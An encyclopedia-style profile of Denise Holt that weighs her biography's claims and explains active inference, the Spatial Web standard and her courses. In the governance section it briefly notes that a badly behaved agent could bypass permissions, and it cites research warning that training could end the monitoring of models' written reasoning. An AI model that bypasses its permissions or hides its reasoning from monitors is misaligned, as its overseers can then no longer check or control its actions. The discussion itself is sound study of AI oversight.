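# Denise Holt: founder of AIX Global Media and host of the Spatial Web AI Podcast

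## Her career before 2022, and the two technologies she took up

Denise Holt is an American entrepreneur, podcaster and teacher known for explaining active inference and the Spatial Web to a business audience. Active inference is an approach to artificial intelligence that comes out of neuroscience, and the Spatial Web is a set of proposed internet standards for connecting people, places, objects and software agents. She has worked on both since 2022. She is the founder and chief executive of AIX Global Media, now AIX Global Innovations, and hosts the Spatial Web AI Podcast. Her earlier career was in small businesses and then social media consulting. Most accounts of it are biographies that she or her companies supplied, but a few records from 2014 and 2015 make it possible to check some of the larger claims.

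### Social business, 2014–15

In 2014 Holt ran a consultancy, Social Intel, Inc., which advised companies on using social media with customers and staff, a field then called social business. She specialised in employee advocacy, which means getting employees to post about their employer from their own accounts. On 30 July 2014 she gave an hour-long webinar on it for the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body. The listing, ANA's *5 Keys To Activating Your Employees As Brand Advocates* (2014), names her as Social Intel's chief executive and founder. The pitch was that people trust employees more than brands, so they reshare an employee's post 5 to 10 times as often as the same content from the brand. The listing cites no source for that figure.

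Her speaker profile for that year's Employee Advocacy Summit, Social Media Today's *Denise Holt*, also has her teaching in HR.com's online conferences, where human resources staff could earn certification credits. It describes her as an entrepreneur since her early twenties who had co-founded and run local service companies, a design showroom and a commercial importing business. A conference biography from the following year, The Social Shake-Up's *Denise Holt*, puts the start at age 23 and adds digital media and mobile gaming. Neither profile names any of these early businesses, so there is not much to check. The same goes for the ventures in consumer electronics, drones and blockchain that appear, without names or dates, in her company's current biography, AIX Global Innovations' *Who is Denise Holt?*

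The podcasting is much better documented. *In the news* (2014), a press page kept by the Social Arts & Science Institute, the training company of one of her regular panellists, lists the first episode of Holt's *Social Business Helpline* under 26 February 2014. Listeners phoned in practical questions, and a panel of consultants and marketers answered them. Callers asked whether Facebook advertising was still worth the money after the latest algorithm change, and how to get executives to use social media at all. An extended episode in May opened with a segment on how the congressman Eric Swalwell, a friend of Holt's, used social media to keep in touch with his district.

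Later in 2014 the show seems to have become the *Collaborative IQ Podcast*. This is a fairly safe inference because the host and phone number are the same, and seven of the eight panellists Social Media Today listed for the new show had already answered questions on the old one. Holt's company also changed, from Social Intel, Inc. in her 2014 profiles to Collaborative IQ, Inc. in 2015. She may have renamed the firm or started another.

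An episode tied to the Employee Advocacy Summit dealt with how to put a value on social reach and when an advocacy programme becomes too much work for the size of the company. Social Media Today's notes for episode 12 have a question about social media in regulated industries alongside an exclusive performance by a teenage rock band. At least one guest brought a subject closer to her later interests. Meeco's *Podcast retaining ownership of your personal data* is a guest's write-up of a conversation with Holt about who controls the data that people leave behind them online. (In 2025 she went back to an interview from 2015 in an episode of her present podcast.)

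Holt was mostly the host on these shows. She found people who knew a new field, asked them ordinary questions and presented the answers for managers. This format makes her later work on active inference look less like a break with her earlier career.

### The tipping app and its patent

By 2015 Holt was also co-founder and chief marketing officer of GratZeez, Inc., and the patent in her biography probably comes from this work. AIX Global Innovations describes her as an inventor on "a patented fintech system for touchless payments" but gives no patent number. *Design framework and apparatus for paying gratitudes*, a US application by Seidman, Holt and colleagues (2015), fits that description. It names four inventors and assigns the rights to GratZeez, LLC.

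Restaurants let customers add a tip to a card payment, but most hairdressers, tour guides and dog walkers could take tips only in cash. People could pay each other by phone, but this required an email address or user name, which strangers may not want to exchange. Many workers also cannot carry a phone on duty. In the GratZeez design, the customer's phone reads its own location and a server sends back a list of nearby workers, with those on duty at the top. The customer picks a name and enters an amount, and the server transfers the money. The worker doesn't need a phone at that moment. The other claims add features such as tip pools that a manager approves at the end of a shift, ratings, automatic donations to charity and a yearly summary of tip income.

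Holt is a named inventor on a phone payment system, as the biography says, but the word "patented" is doubtful. The inventors filed the application on 15 April 2015, a year after a provisional filing. The patent office published it on 22 October 2015 as US 2015/0302388 A1, where "A1" marks a published application. The US office publishes most applications about eighteen months after the first filing, whether or not an examiner ever allows them, so publication shows only that four people applied for a patent.

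Patent Leaderboard's *Glenn R. Seidman*, a third-party list, has 20 issued patents for the lead inventor, with dates up to 2023. The tipping system is not among them, which also suggests that no patent was granted. This isn't conclusive, because the list and the application use different forms of Seidman's name, so the list could have missed a patent. A patent number from Holt's company would confirm a grant. Without one, the evidence supports describing Holt as an "inventor on a patent application".

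### One of 32, or one of the top 30?

Holt's best-known credential from these years is that IBM named her a "futurist". It exists in three versions.

The oldest account of Holt's selection as a futurist is in her 2015 biography for The Social Shake-Up, a social media conference. It says she had "recently" become one of 32 "VIP Influencer 'Futurists'" chosen by IBM Social Business and the marketing agency PureMatter for a project called "Hacking the Future of Work". Her speaker page for the 2025 SXSW festival in Austin lists her "among the top 30 VIP Futurists" of 2014 and doesn't mention PureMatter. AIX Global Innovations also says "top 30" but gives the year as 2015, and adds that IBM selected her for "an exclusive think tank with the IBM Watson team" (Watson is IBM's artificial intelligence brand). None of the three accounts is independent of Holt. Speakers supply their own conference biographies,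 and SXSW states that participants write its programme descriptions.

The notes to Holt's own podcast are the best evidence of what the programme was, because she wrote them while it was under way and had no reason yet to polish her account. The summit episode of 2014 links to the "Future of Work project by PureMatter, sponsored by IBM". In episode 11, according to Social Media Today, Holt reversed the usual format and asked her listeners a question about "hacking the future of work", under the project's hashtag, #NewWayToWork. Bryan Kramer, who ran PureMatter, was the guest on episode 12, and the notes link to YouTube videos of the project's futurists.

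All of this looks like influencer marketing, in which a sponsor pays an agency to recruit people who have an audience in the right trade, and those people talk about the sponsor's theme on their own channels. Holt had a podcast about social business, which was what IBM Social Business sold software for. Being picked shows that she had some standing in that trade in 2014, but not that IBM compared technology forecasters and ranked her near the top.

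The changes in wording all make her selection sound more prestigious. "Top 30" suggests a ranking, while "one of 32" only gives the size of the group, and the later wording drops "influencer", which explained what the group was for. The date is more likely 2014, since the project was already running that year, though a 2015 biography that says "recently" could fit either year. Her company is so far the only source for the Watson think tank. Neither the 2015 biography nor the podcast notes mention Watson, but IBM may well have invited the group to a session with the Watson team later. An accurate summary would be that IBM and PureMatter named her one of 32 "VIP Influencer Futurists" for a campaign on the future of work.

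### Active inference

VERSES AI Inc., a company listed in Canada, has worked on both of the technologies that Holt took up in 2022. It originated the Spatial Web protocol and developed active inference software. *The Spatial Web*, an introduction by Sayegh, Essafi Tremblay and colleagues at VERSES and the allied Spatial Web Foundation, names Karl Friston as the company's chief science officer. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is mainly responsible for the development of active inference.

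Active inference starts from the idea that an agent, whether an animal or a program, has a model of how the world produces what it senses and uses it to predict what it will sense next. When a prediction is wrong, the agent can revise its beliefs or act on the world to make the prediction come true. In this theory, perception and action are both ways of reducing the same quantity, called free energy.

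To define it, let *s* stand for the hidden state of the world and *o* for what the agent observes. The agent's model assigns a probability p(o, s) to each combination of the two. Its current belief about the hidden state is q(s). Free energy is then

F = Σ q(s) · ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ]

where the sum runs over all the hidden states. The same quantity splits into two parts:

F = (distance between q(s) and the correct belief p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

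The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is never negative. The other part, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the model. Free energy therefore can't be smaller than the surprise, and it equals the surprise only when the agent believes exactly what the evidence warrants.

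A robot is outside a closed room that is equally likely to be occupied or empty, and it sees light under the door. Its model gives light a probability of 0.8 if the room is occupied and 0.2 if it is empty, so the probability of light and an occupied room is 0.4, and the probability of light and an empty room is 0.1. If the robot ignores the light and stays at 50/50, its free energy is F = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.92. If it moves to 80/20 in favour of "occupied", then F = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. That is the minimum, and 80/20 is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. If the robot became certain the room was occupied, F would rise back to about 0.92. Minimising free energy therefore discourages both ignoring evidence and overconfidence.

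The remaining 0.69 is entirely surprise, because light had a probability of one half and −ln 0.5 is 0.69. The agent can't reduce this by changing its beliefs about the observation, but it can act to influence what it observes next. It compares possible actions by estimating the free energy it expects from each, and an action scores well for two separate reasons.

One is information. The robot's uncertainty, in the same units, is 0.69 before it looks under the door and 0.50 afterwards, whatever it sees, so looking provides 0.19 of information. A broken sensor that reported light at random would provide none, and the robot would have no reason to consult it. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) calls the drive to resolve uncertainty "curiosity" and puts it at the centre of its account of intelligence.

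The other reason is preference. Designers write an agent's goals into its model as observations it expects to make. A robot that "expects" a full battery finds a low one surprising, so it goes to recharge. The method is elegant, but because designers can choose any expectations, almost any behaviour counts as minimising free energy. The principle therefore predicts little until somebody writes down a particular model.

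Machine learning researchers have long used this formula with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound", to train ordinary neural networks. Active inference is distinctive because it uses one framework for perceiving, learning and choosing actions.

Sayegh and colleagues claim much more for active inference, including that agents using it are "explainable and self-learning by design". "Explainable" is clearly right for the robot at the door, since anyone can read the 0.8 and see why its estimate changed. It may not hold for a model with millions of learned parameters, and their introduction reports no experiment on this. They also contrast active inference with "narrow, task-specific algorithms" that they say are reaching their limits, but the comparison is weak because it leaves out the obvious rival, general-purpose language models.

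### The Spatial Web

The Spatial Web, by contrast, is a plan for infrastructure. The present web links pages. HTML describes what is on a page and HTTP transfers it, but neither has a built-in way to represent a physical place, who owns it, or what a visitor may do there. The Spatial Web is meant to add these through two counterparts, the Hyperspace Modeling Language (HSML) for description and the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol (HSTP) for interaction. An IEEE working group formed in 2020 developed both under project P2874, which produced the standard IEEE 2874.

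HSML is a language that can describe, for example, both a delivery drone and the airspace it needs to cross above a hospital. The drone's description covers its identity, operator, weight and planned flight. The airspace's description covers its boundaries, the authority in charge of it and the conditions of entry, such as a two-kilogram weight limit, a certified operator and no flights while the rescue helicopter is in use. Because both descriptions use the same vocabulary, software from different makers can compare them.

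HSTP governs the exchange that follows. The drone sends a request to enter, with digital certificates as its credentials. The software responsible for the airspace checks the certificates, compares the request with the conditions written in HSML, such as "no drones over two kilograms", and replies with a refusal or a permission, perhaps for ten minutes along one corridor. The protocol takes a zero-trust approach, in which every party has to prove its identity and rights at each interaction, even if the others already know it.

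Sayegh and colleagues stress that such a network is "permissioned" by design, unlike the open web, and they say this makes it safer and more reliable. That may be true, but they also credit the old web's openness with letting people adapt it to uses its designers never planned for, and a network that requires credentials for every step loses some of that adaptability. Adoption is another difficulty, because a drone over a hospital can send a well-formed request and get no answer if the hospital doesn't run the necessary software.

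The scheme also depends on turning laws into a form that machines can apply, and Sayegh and colleagues concede that the ambiguity of legal language makes this a significant challenge. A ban on "careless" flying, for example, is much harder to translate than a weight limit.

Each technology can be used without the other. The robot at the door works without HSML, and a drone could file an HSTP request whatever kind of program was flying it. Friston and colleagues argue for joining the two in a white paper from December 2022, whose twenty authors include the VERSES founders Gabriel René and Dan Mapes. They imagine many active inference agents, human and artificial, pooling what they know. One agent can use another's beliefs only if their models partly overlap. For example, "occupied" has to mean the same thing to the robot at the door and the robot down the hall. A shared modelling language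 would provide this overlap and a transaction protocol would carry the beliefs between agents, so they propose building both as the first step. The paper sets out a research programme for a decade or more, and was published the year Holt began writing about the field.

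## The podcast, the articles and the 2023 talk

Holt first published on these subjects under the name Spatial Web AI, before founding her company. Her profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, includes a June 2023 video description that gives her title as "Founder, Spatial Web AI". By September she was also "President & Host of AI TV Network", according to the session listing in IoT World Today's *Unlocking Tomorrow's Enterprise* (2023). Neither her company's current biography nor her 2025 SXSW page includes that second title.

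AIX Global Media appears a little later, in the notes to Holt's *Spatial Web AI Podcast* readings of two articles from 1 and 10 January 2024. These notes link to the company's website and include an invitation to makers of "amazing AI tools" to apply for a spotlight on the show. The notes to her readings of December 2023 articles have no such link, so she probably launched the company around the turn of 2024, but her official biography gives no founding date. Her SXSW speaker page describes the firm as "an AI tech accelerator and educator". Accelerators usually fund and mentor start-ups, which goes well beyond featuring them on a podcast.

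The show goes by Spatial Web AI Podcast throughout its listing, and "AIX Global podcast" doesn't seem to have been one of its titles. A 2025 blockchain venture called AIX Global appears to have no connection with Holt.

### The podcast

Holt was hosting the show by 13 June 2023, when she appeared on another podcast, No Way Out, in the episode *Explainable AI* (2023). The show may have begun some months earlier. In January 2026 the podcast directory Castbox listed 44 episodes. Of the first 20 listed, eight are interviews, seven are Holt reading her own articles aloud, and five are recordings of events or her reports on them. She also released some of her monthly Learning Lab LIVE classes as episodes. The show has only seven subscribers on Castbox, but Castbox is a small app, and the show is also on YouTube, Spotify and Apple.

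The interviews run to an hour or more, and many are fairly technical. Bert de Vries, a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, explained how a brain might use Bayes' rule to correct its predictions and described RxInfer, a software toolbox for building such models. Mahault Albarracin, a research director at VERSES, has appeared at least twice, first on 20 November 2023, during the leadership crisis at OpenAI, which got its own segment. Listeners hear a lot about the faults of large language models and little from anyone inclined to defend them. Going by the notes, none of the eight interviews is with someone who builds these models.

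Holt's interview with Katryna Dow, founder of the data privacy company Meeco, came out on 31 March 2025, ten years to the day after their first. Dow looked back on her early warnings about personal data in light of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the Facebook data of millions of people. They also talked about European privacy law and digital identity systems that don't depend on one central database. Holt included the audio of the 2015 interview at the end so listeners can check the predictions.

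The April 2025 episode with Brett Kagan, chief scientist of Cortical Labs, was about computers that contain living human neurons. The company's best-known experiment, DishBrain, connected neurons on a grid of electrodes to the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signalled where the ball was, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse after a hit and random noise after a miss. If neurons act to avoid surprise, as Friston's free energy principle implies, they should get better at hitting the ball, and they did improve somewhat. Holt's notes say the experiment "validated" the principle, which is too strong. The result could have counted against the principle and didn't, but a modest improvement at Pong is also compatible with other accounts of how neurons learn.

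In October 2025 she recorded interviews with Friston and with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's language models. She used both in an article about Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. The summary in AIX Global Innovations' *Insights + Analysis + Publications* opens with the verdict that "deep learning is rubbish". LeCun is an odd target, because he also thinks language models are not enough and wants machines that learn a model of the world. Friston's complaint, as the summary presents it, is that a system should represent how unsure it is, not only predict patterns. The summary then moves immediately to Seed IQ, the software Holt's company sells.

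### The articles

Holt has written for her own blog, Medium, LinkedIn, Substack and HackerNoon, often publishing the same material on several of them. A video of her talk at a November 2024 symposium appeared on Substack on November 25, and her article about it, *Exploring the Spatial Web Protocol* (2024), appeared on HackerNoon the next day. Her Substack had twelve posts between October 2024 and June 2025, including a Thanksgiving message and a class reminder.

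*Spatial Web Demands a New Protocol*, published on HackerNoon as the fourth part of a series that appears to be hers, is typical of the explanatory pieces. It presents the history of the internet as a sequence of protocols: TCP/IP connected computers in the 1970s, HTTP added websites in the 1990s, and each new layer left the old ones working. It argues that the existing protocols are too limited for smart devices and augmented reality, so the Spatial Web's protocol, HSTP, has to come next. A reader with no technical background could follow all of this. The article is weaker at distinguishing what a protocol could do from what people will do with it. It says that "everyone naturally wants to be on this new network", although there would be no network to join for years.

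The other kind of article announces a breakthrough or a victory. *Active Inference AI: The Future of Enterprise Operations and Industry Innovation*, which Holt published on Substack on 28 October 2024, opens with a forecast that active inference would displace language models "in the coming year". *Friston's Law Is Proven*, from August 2023, describes a Japanese experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to separate mixed signals much as the free energy principle predicts. The experiment supports the theory, but it can't prove how a whole brain learns.

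### The talk of 23 June 2023

Holt's best-known talk was a 2023 livestream for the Active Inference Institute, which teaches and promotes active inference. Her Qwoted profile describes it as a walkthrough of "the whole AI Spatial Web system". Describing the system in an interview that August, she told Defiance Media (2023) that the web would move from sites to spaces in which software can locate and program every object, and that active inference programs could report on their own decisions.

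The talk is archived on Zenodo, an open research repository, as *Active Inference AI & the Spatial Web* (2023). The record contains a transcript from 3 July 2023, generated from the Institute's working files. The company calls it "a citable preprint". It is citable, since Zenodo gives every record a permanent identifier, but its type is "Presentation", not "Preprint". Zenodo has a separate "Preprint" label, which appears for example on *An Organic Operator and AI Operator Collaborative Review of Active Inference* (2026).

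A preprint is a research paper released before peer review, and readers expect it to make a claim and give the evidence, methods and references needed to check it. The Zenodo record is a transcript, which only establishes what somebody said on a certain day. Anyone who sees it called a "preprint" in a biography will mistake it for a paper by Holt. The Institute has also posted transcripts of other livestreams, so archiving this one was not a special honour.

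AIX Global Innovations also calls the record "the first academic record of its kind" and says Holt was the first to "formally introduce and teach" the convergence of the two technologies. The white paper by Friston and colleagues had proposed that convergence in December 2022, six months before the talk, and its abstract already referred to a future "hyper-spatial web". Holt wrote an article about the paper and read it aloud on her podcast. She had also covered much of the talk's material ten days earlier, in the 76-minute interview on No Way Out.

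Her profile calls the talk the first "comprehensive walkthrough". That may be true in a narrower sense, since she may well have been the first person outside VERSES to explain the whole scheme to a general audience at that length. Nobody else seems to claim to have been first.

### Would it make AI governable?

The podcast's description promises AI that is "knowable, explainable, and capable of human governance". Holt's case for this is that people can read an agent's model, the network can block actions the agent has no permission to take, and control is spread over many agents, so no single one runs everything.

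The first part is true of small models that people build by hand, like that of the robot at the door. A model is harder to interpret when the program learns it. A designer who labels a hidden state "occupied" knows what it means, but a state that the program discovered has no label, so somebody has to work out what it stands for. Researchers who study neural networks already have this problem.

Active inference and language models may not be as different as Holt suggests. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) interviews Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who has argued that language models themselves fit much of the active inference picture. He thinks they mainly lack a tight loop between acting and observing the results. If he is right, a system can fit the theory without being explainable.

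Holt could reply that explicit probabilities are useful even without labels, because they show how unsure an agent was and which outcome it preferred. This seems right, and the information could be very useful in a warehouse or a power grid. But people could know why an agent did something and still be unable to stop it.

No Way Out's interview with Holt and the technology policy expert David Bray describes "pre-compute permissions and constraints," which are supposed to let people specify what may happen with their digital identity before any software acts on it. VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* makes the same case for institutions, with the two Spatial Web languages setting the rules that software agents must follow.

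Permissions control access much better than they control use. If a woman lets a pharmacy see her location for one hour, for a delivery, and forbids it to sell the data, the network can enforce the time limit by refusing requests after the hour. It can't enforce the ban on selling, because the pharmacy already has a copy and can send it to a data broker over the ordinary internet. Permissions also bind only software that uses the protocol, and a badly behaved agent has an incentive to bypass it.

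The best answer to this is that some controls are hard to bypass. A lock, a drone or a hospital pump can be built to ignore any command without a valid permission, and a regulator can require manufacturers to build it that way. The idea is therefore promising for physical machines. It is much weaker for information, which anyone can copy, and a lot of what people fear from AI involves information.

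Holt's 2024 symposium talk was about the last part of the case, decentralised AI. Many small agents would each work with local knowledge, close to where the data arises, so no single model or company would be in charge and no single failure would bring everything down. But a group of agents can do damage that none of them would do alone. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading programs, each following its own rules, reacted to one another, and US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Decentralisation also makes it harder to tell who is responsible and whom to contact when something has to be stopped.

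Thiruvengada of VERSES has said that decentralised systems become possible "if you have multiple agents that can coordinate and act with governance". This assumes governance, which is what needed to be shown. Supporters can point out that local limits contain faults, as trading halts do on stock exchanges, but exchanges and regulators impose those halts centrally. The Spatial Web may be a good system, but it is less decentralised than it sounds. It has central points, such as the authorities that issue credentials, and how governable it is would depend largely on how well they worked.

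### Deep learning and its limits

Holt also argues that language models are reaching their limits, and in February 2025 she wrote that active inference was already "surpassing" them. But the year covered by her October 2024 forecast ended without active inference displacing them.

Since then deep learning has made some of its largest advances, which it would not have done if it had reached its limits. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. That July, still within the year of Holt's forecast, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. By late 2026 such systems were solving famous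 open problems in mathematics and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

These results don't bear on one version of the claim. In *Beyond the Engine*, Macrine (2026) argues that language models produce sophisticated outputs without being autonomous agents in the full sense, and that active inference is a better route to agency. This argument is about what agency is, so it gives a business no reason to expect that language models will stop improving at the work the business needs done.

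Holt's complaints about energy use and the need for huge amounts of data are also separate from what the models can do. She was wrong about how far they could go, but she had a point about how hard they are to oversee, and her worry about their opacity has gained support. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that changes in training could take away people's current ability to oversee language models partly by reading their written reasoning.

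### The "third foundational protocol"

Holt's biography calls the Spatial Web standard "the third official foundational protocol of the internet", after TCP/IP and HTTP. IEEE (2025), the engineering body that also standardises Ethernet and Wi-Fi, lists 28 May 2025 as the date of board approval for the standard, IEEE 2874-2025 (Holt's Substack gives 29 May). The scope on the same page covers descriptions, credentials, a format for querying what is in a given space, and contracts that both people and machines can read.

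The ranking does not come from IEEE, whose description of the standard uses neither "third" nor "foundational". The IEEE (2025) list of approvals for that day includes it among 19 new standards and gives it no special status. Others on the list cover docking ports for cleaning robots and maps of icing. The blog post *Standards rule the world!* (2025) quotes a more enthusiastic article in IEEE's magazine, *Spectrum*, which refers to "a new phase of the Internet". The ranking has spread beyond Holt, though. Tarawneh (2026) uses nearly the same words in *Now Meet the Standard Giving the Physical World a Mind*, an article for the consultancy Crowe.

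"Official" is wrong, because no organization assigns such numbers. The count is also arbitrary. The internet depends on many other protocols, including those that turn domain names into addresses and route traffic between networks. Email, which the HackerNoon article credits to TCP/IP, has its own protocol. And HTTP became foundational because millions of people built websites with it, and a vote could not have made that happen.

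The 2025 document may not even be a protocol in the same sense as the other two. The 2020 project request, which the HackerNoon article reproduces, said the standard "describes a Hyperspace Transaction Protocol". The working group's later statement of scope, on IEEE's website, calls it a "reference model" that sets requirements for implementation specifications "to be developed". *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved*, from the site of the group's vice chair, confirms that those specifications, including the ones for HSML and HSTP, were still in progress after ratification. Guidance on governance was also still to come. Two programmers can write web software separately from the HTTP specification and expect it to work together, but the Spatial Web's equivalent was unfinished when Holt announced that the third protocol had arrived.

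The HackerNoon article says "no company can own" a core standard, which is formally true. But the standard's text is identical to a base document from the Spatial Web Foundation, an ally of VERSES, and Gabriel René, a founder of VERSES, chaired the working group. Although the group reviewed the document and the foundation may have revised its draft in response, the contents still come from a small circle of people.

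Holt's company says she belonged to the working group and "played a role in the development and adoption" of the standard, but doesn't say what the role was. According to IEEE's *Meeting Agenda & Minutes*, only members can see the minutes, so outsiders can't check what she contributed. Her membership is plausible, since she followed the project closely for years. It is fair to describe her as a member based on her company's statement, but calling her one of the standard's developers would require evidence of a named task, a draft or a vote.

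## Courses, community and the tie to VERSES

Holt runs a monthly online class called Learning Lab LIVE and a community platform called Learning Lab Central. She also offers a seven-course certification for business people and has announced a programme for schools and universities. Nearly all the information about these comes from her or her company.

### The live classes

Holt has hosted Learning Lab LIVE since January 2024. AIX Global Innovations calls it "a public educational broadcast and discussion forum" and says its guests have come from VERSES, neuroscience, AI safety and spatial computing. The sessions were less public at first. In June 2024 podcast notes on Audible, Holt describes them as "exclusive invite-only" and directs listeners to her Substack to find out how to attend.

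The Substack is free with paid extras, according to Reletter's directory entry, *Spatial Web AI by Denise Holt*. One of the extras was her *Ultimate Resource Guide*, a collection of links on active inference and VERSES's technology. It is unclear whether the classes were free, and her company's biography includes no attendance figures.

Some of the classes formed a numbered course. "Unit 7", in about September 2024, covered a type of model that VERSES had just introduced. Other classes had broader themes. One, on 15 April 2025, was about explainable AI, and Holt advertised it on her Substack the same day.

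Holt's talk for librarians on 22 August 2024 is a good example of how she teaches beginners. The Gigabit Libraries Network, which works with the international federation of library associations, hosted it. In her notes, Holt starts with the Spatial Web's description language, HSML, and its protocol, HSTP, which she said would let different technologies work together. She then covers VERSES and its donation of the protocol to IEEE, Friston's theory as the basis for a new kind of AI, and uses such as smart cities and data privacy. The order is clear for newcomers, but it also makes one company's products look like the natural next stage of the internet. Holt mentions no rival approaches or unsolved problems in the notes.

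### The certification

Holt opened Learning Lab Central and the seven courses on 15 January 2025 in what she called a "soft-launch". She had been collecting waitlist names through Emmersion Publishing's website since at least September 2024. People who pass all seven courses become a "Certified Specialist: Active Inference AI and Spatial Web Technologies". Her company says the programme is for enterprise teams, developers and "forward-looking leaders".

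The only figure for student numbers comes from Holt, who reported in the Active Inference Institute's *February 2025 Newsletter* (2025) that the first five students had passed all seven courses over the past month. Five graduates is a reasonable start for a new course on an obscure subject, but it is small for what her company calls a "global education platform". Their pace suggests that the courses are fairly short, or that the first students already knew much of the material from her classes. The figure is from the launch period and doesn't show how many people have enrolled since.

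Her company's biography gives no price and names no outside body that accredits the certificate, which the company would have every reason to mention. As far as the biography shows, Holt designed the courses, runs the platform and stands behind the qualification herself. Plenty of useful professional courses have no accreditation, but the value of this certificate depends on how much an employer trusts Holt.

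The biography calls the series "SCORM-based". SCORM is a technical format for packaging online lessons so that a company's training software can run them and record who finished and with what score. Courses on any subject and of any quality can use it, so the label is not evidence that the series is good.

Some of the marketing relies on fear. Holt's company quotes her as saying that people who don't understand the convergence of the two technologies "risk becoming obsolete". On Qwoted, she warns that companies and individuals outside the new network will be "invisible in Web 3.0". The network's specifications are still unfinished, so it's hard to see why a manager would need to hurry.

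Smart Campus was still only a plan in late 2025. Holt's biography from that time says she was developing the programme to bring "foundational knowledge of intelligent systems" into American high schools and universities. It doesn't mention a participating school, a start date or a price.

### The research behind the lessons

Holt's company lists four main scientific subjects in the curriculum. One is the free energy principle, and the other three are VERSES research: renormalizing generative models (RGMs), AXIOM and VBGS.

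Unit 7 covered RGMs, which learn to describe the same thing at several scales. Given a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, an RGM might divide it into 64 blocks of four by four. For each block, it learns a short list of patterns that tend to occur, such as an edge or a patch of one colour. It then joins the blocks four at a time into 16 groups and learns which patterns tend to occur together. Two more rounds reduce the 16 groups to four and then to one, which represents the whole picture. The model treats time in the same way, so a high-level state can represent a sequence of events, such as a ball crossing the screen. To predict or plan, the model starts at the top level and fills in the detail below.

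Friston and his colleagues introduced the method in the 2024 paper *From Pixels to Planning*. In *VERSES crafts trail blazing research report on next-gen AI*, the Vancouver investment magazine Mugglehead called the paper "groundbreaking" before it had come out. Holt advertised her class with VERSES's claim that RGMs could perform "any or all of the same tasks as today's AI" far more efficiently. The paper's demonstrations were much more modest, and included recognising handwritten digits, reproducing short video clips and music, and playing simple arcade games. They show that one design can handle several kinds of data, but not that it could write a legal brief or a computer program. Holt may have been more careful in the class than in the advertisement.

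AXIOM is a program that learns to play simple video games. It splits each frame into objects and records their positions and appearance. It then builds a small library of the ways objects move, such as falling or drifting in a straight line, and learns what makes an object switch from one motion to another. After a ball bounces off a paddle, for example, it can predict that the next ball will too. If nothing in the library explains an event, it adds a new entry, and it occasionally merges similar entries. To choose a move, it predicts the result of each option and favors those likely to yield points or useful information.

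VERSES AI's *Active Inference Research* announces that AXIOM beat Dreamer V3, a well-known Google DeepMind program, on the Gameworld 10K games. Each program got 10,000 steps of play to learn a game, which is very little by the standards of the field. The result is evidence that assuming a world made of objects helps a program learn quickly when that assumption is true. But VERSES designed the games, which are simplified imitations of Atari games with plain shapes that are easy to tell apart. Dreamer V3 has to handle a far wider range of settings, including three-dimensional Minecraft.

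François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, told *WIRED* that the work "strikes me as very original" and that more people should try ideas other than large language models, according to TipRanks' *Verses announces third party recognition for digital brain*. His endorsement of the direction is sensible, but he didn't confirm that AXIOM would work on harder problems.

VBGS, or variational Bayes Gaussian splatting, builds a three-dimensional scene from many soft, coloured blobs. It revises its estimate of the blobs as each new image arrives, so it doesn't have to store and replay the old ones. A robot exploring a building could use a method like this.

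All this is real research, and a course that explained it well to managers would be useful. The AXIOM paper came out at the end of May 2025, so Holt has probably updated the courses at least once since their launch. Their weakness is their narrow range, since three of the four subjects come from one company, which had products to sell.

### First and only?

Holt's company calls Learning Lab Central the world's only education platform "solely focused on" active inference and the Spatial Web Protocol. It also calls the certification the "first and only" executive programme in the two subjects.

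Holt's courses can be compared with those of the Active Inference Institute, which hosted her 2023 talk. The Active Inference Institute (2024) describes itself as "an educational organization", and it was running courses before Holt's first live class. According to the Active Inference Institute's *March 2023 Newsletter* (2023), a study group was then working through a draft of an engineering textbook by Sanjeev Namjoshi. The same year, the Institute and Kairos Research gave a twelve-session course on active inference and the social sciences, with discussions after the presentations. By February 2025, a separate textbook group had started its eighth cohort, with registration open to people of any background. According to the Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026), a group was meeting weekly to study Namjoshi's finished book.

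Holt's is not the only place to learn active inference. Her company's claim may still be literally true, because it is about a combination, and other places could teach active inference without offering the rest.

The two organisations also suit different people. Someone who wants to build an active inference program needs the mathematics and would do better in a weekly group that uses an engineering textbook. A manager who wants to know what the terms mean and how the Spatial Web relates to active inference would probably find Holt's courses quicker and easier.

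### Adviser to VERSES

Holt supplied the text of her SXSW 2025 speaker page, which describes her as "an Advisor to VERSES AI". The page doesn't mention when she took the post, what she advised on, or whether VERSES paid her. Small listed companies often give advisers fees, shares or options, but some advisers are unpaid, so the title doesn't show that she had a financial interest.

Holt's adviser post matters because she was also reporting on VERSES. She has called it "arguably the most important company in AI technology", and her Substack profile described her as a "Top Voice" for news and education about it. Audible lists eight of her podcast episodes from January to September 2024, and the notes for all eight mention VERSES, sometimes only in a hashtag. None of the notes mentions an adviser post, though she may not have had one yet.

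Her coverage was consistently favourable. The notes to her reading of an article from 1 January 2024 credit VERSES with a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. That December she published an article headed "VERSES AI Crushes OpenAI o1 in Head to Head Competition". The competition was Mastermind, a board game in which one player works out a hidden code from clues. A program built to reason about uncertainty should be good at this, and in 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a method that cracks any code in the standard game within five guesses. The result was therefore very weak evidence of which system was the better general-purpose AI.

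Holt may well have believed all of it. She was enthusiastic about the technology from the beginning, and people who admire a company are the most likely to advise it. But students and investors who relied on her for news of VERSES needed to know about her connection to the company.

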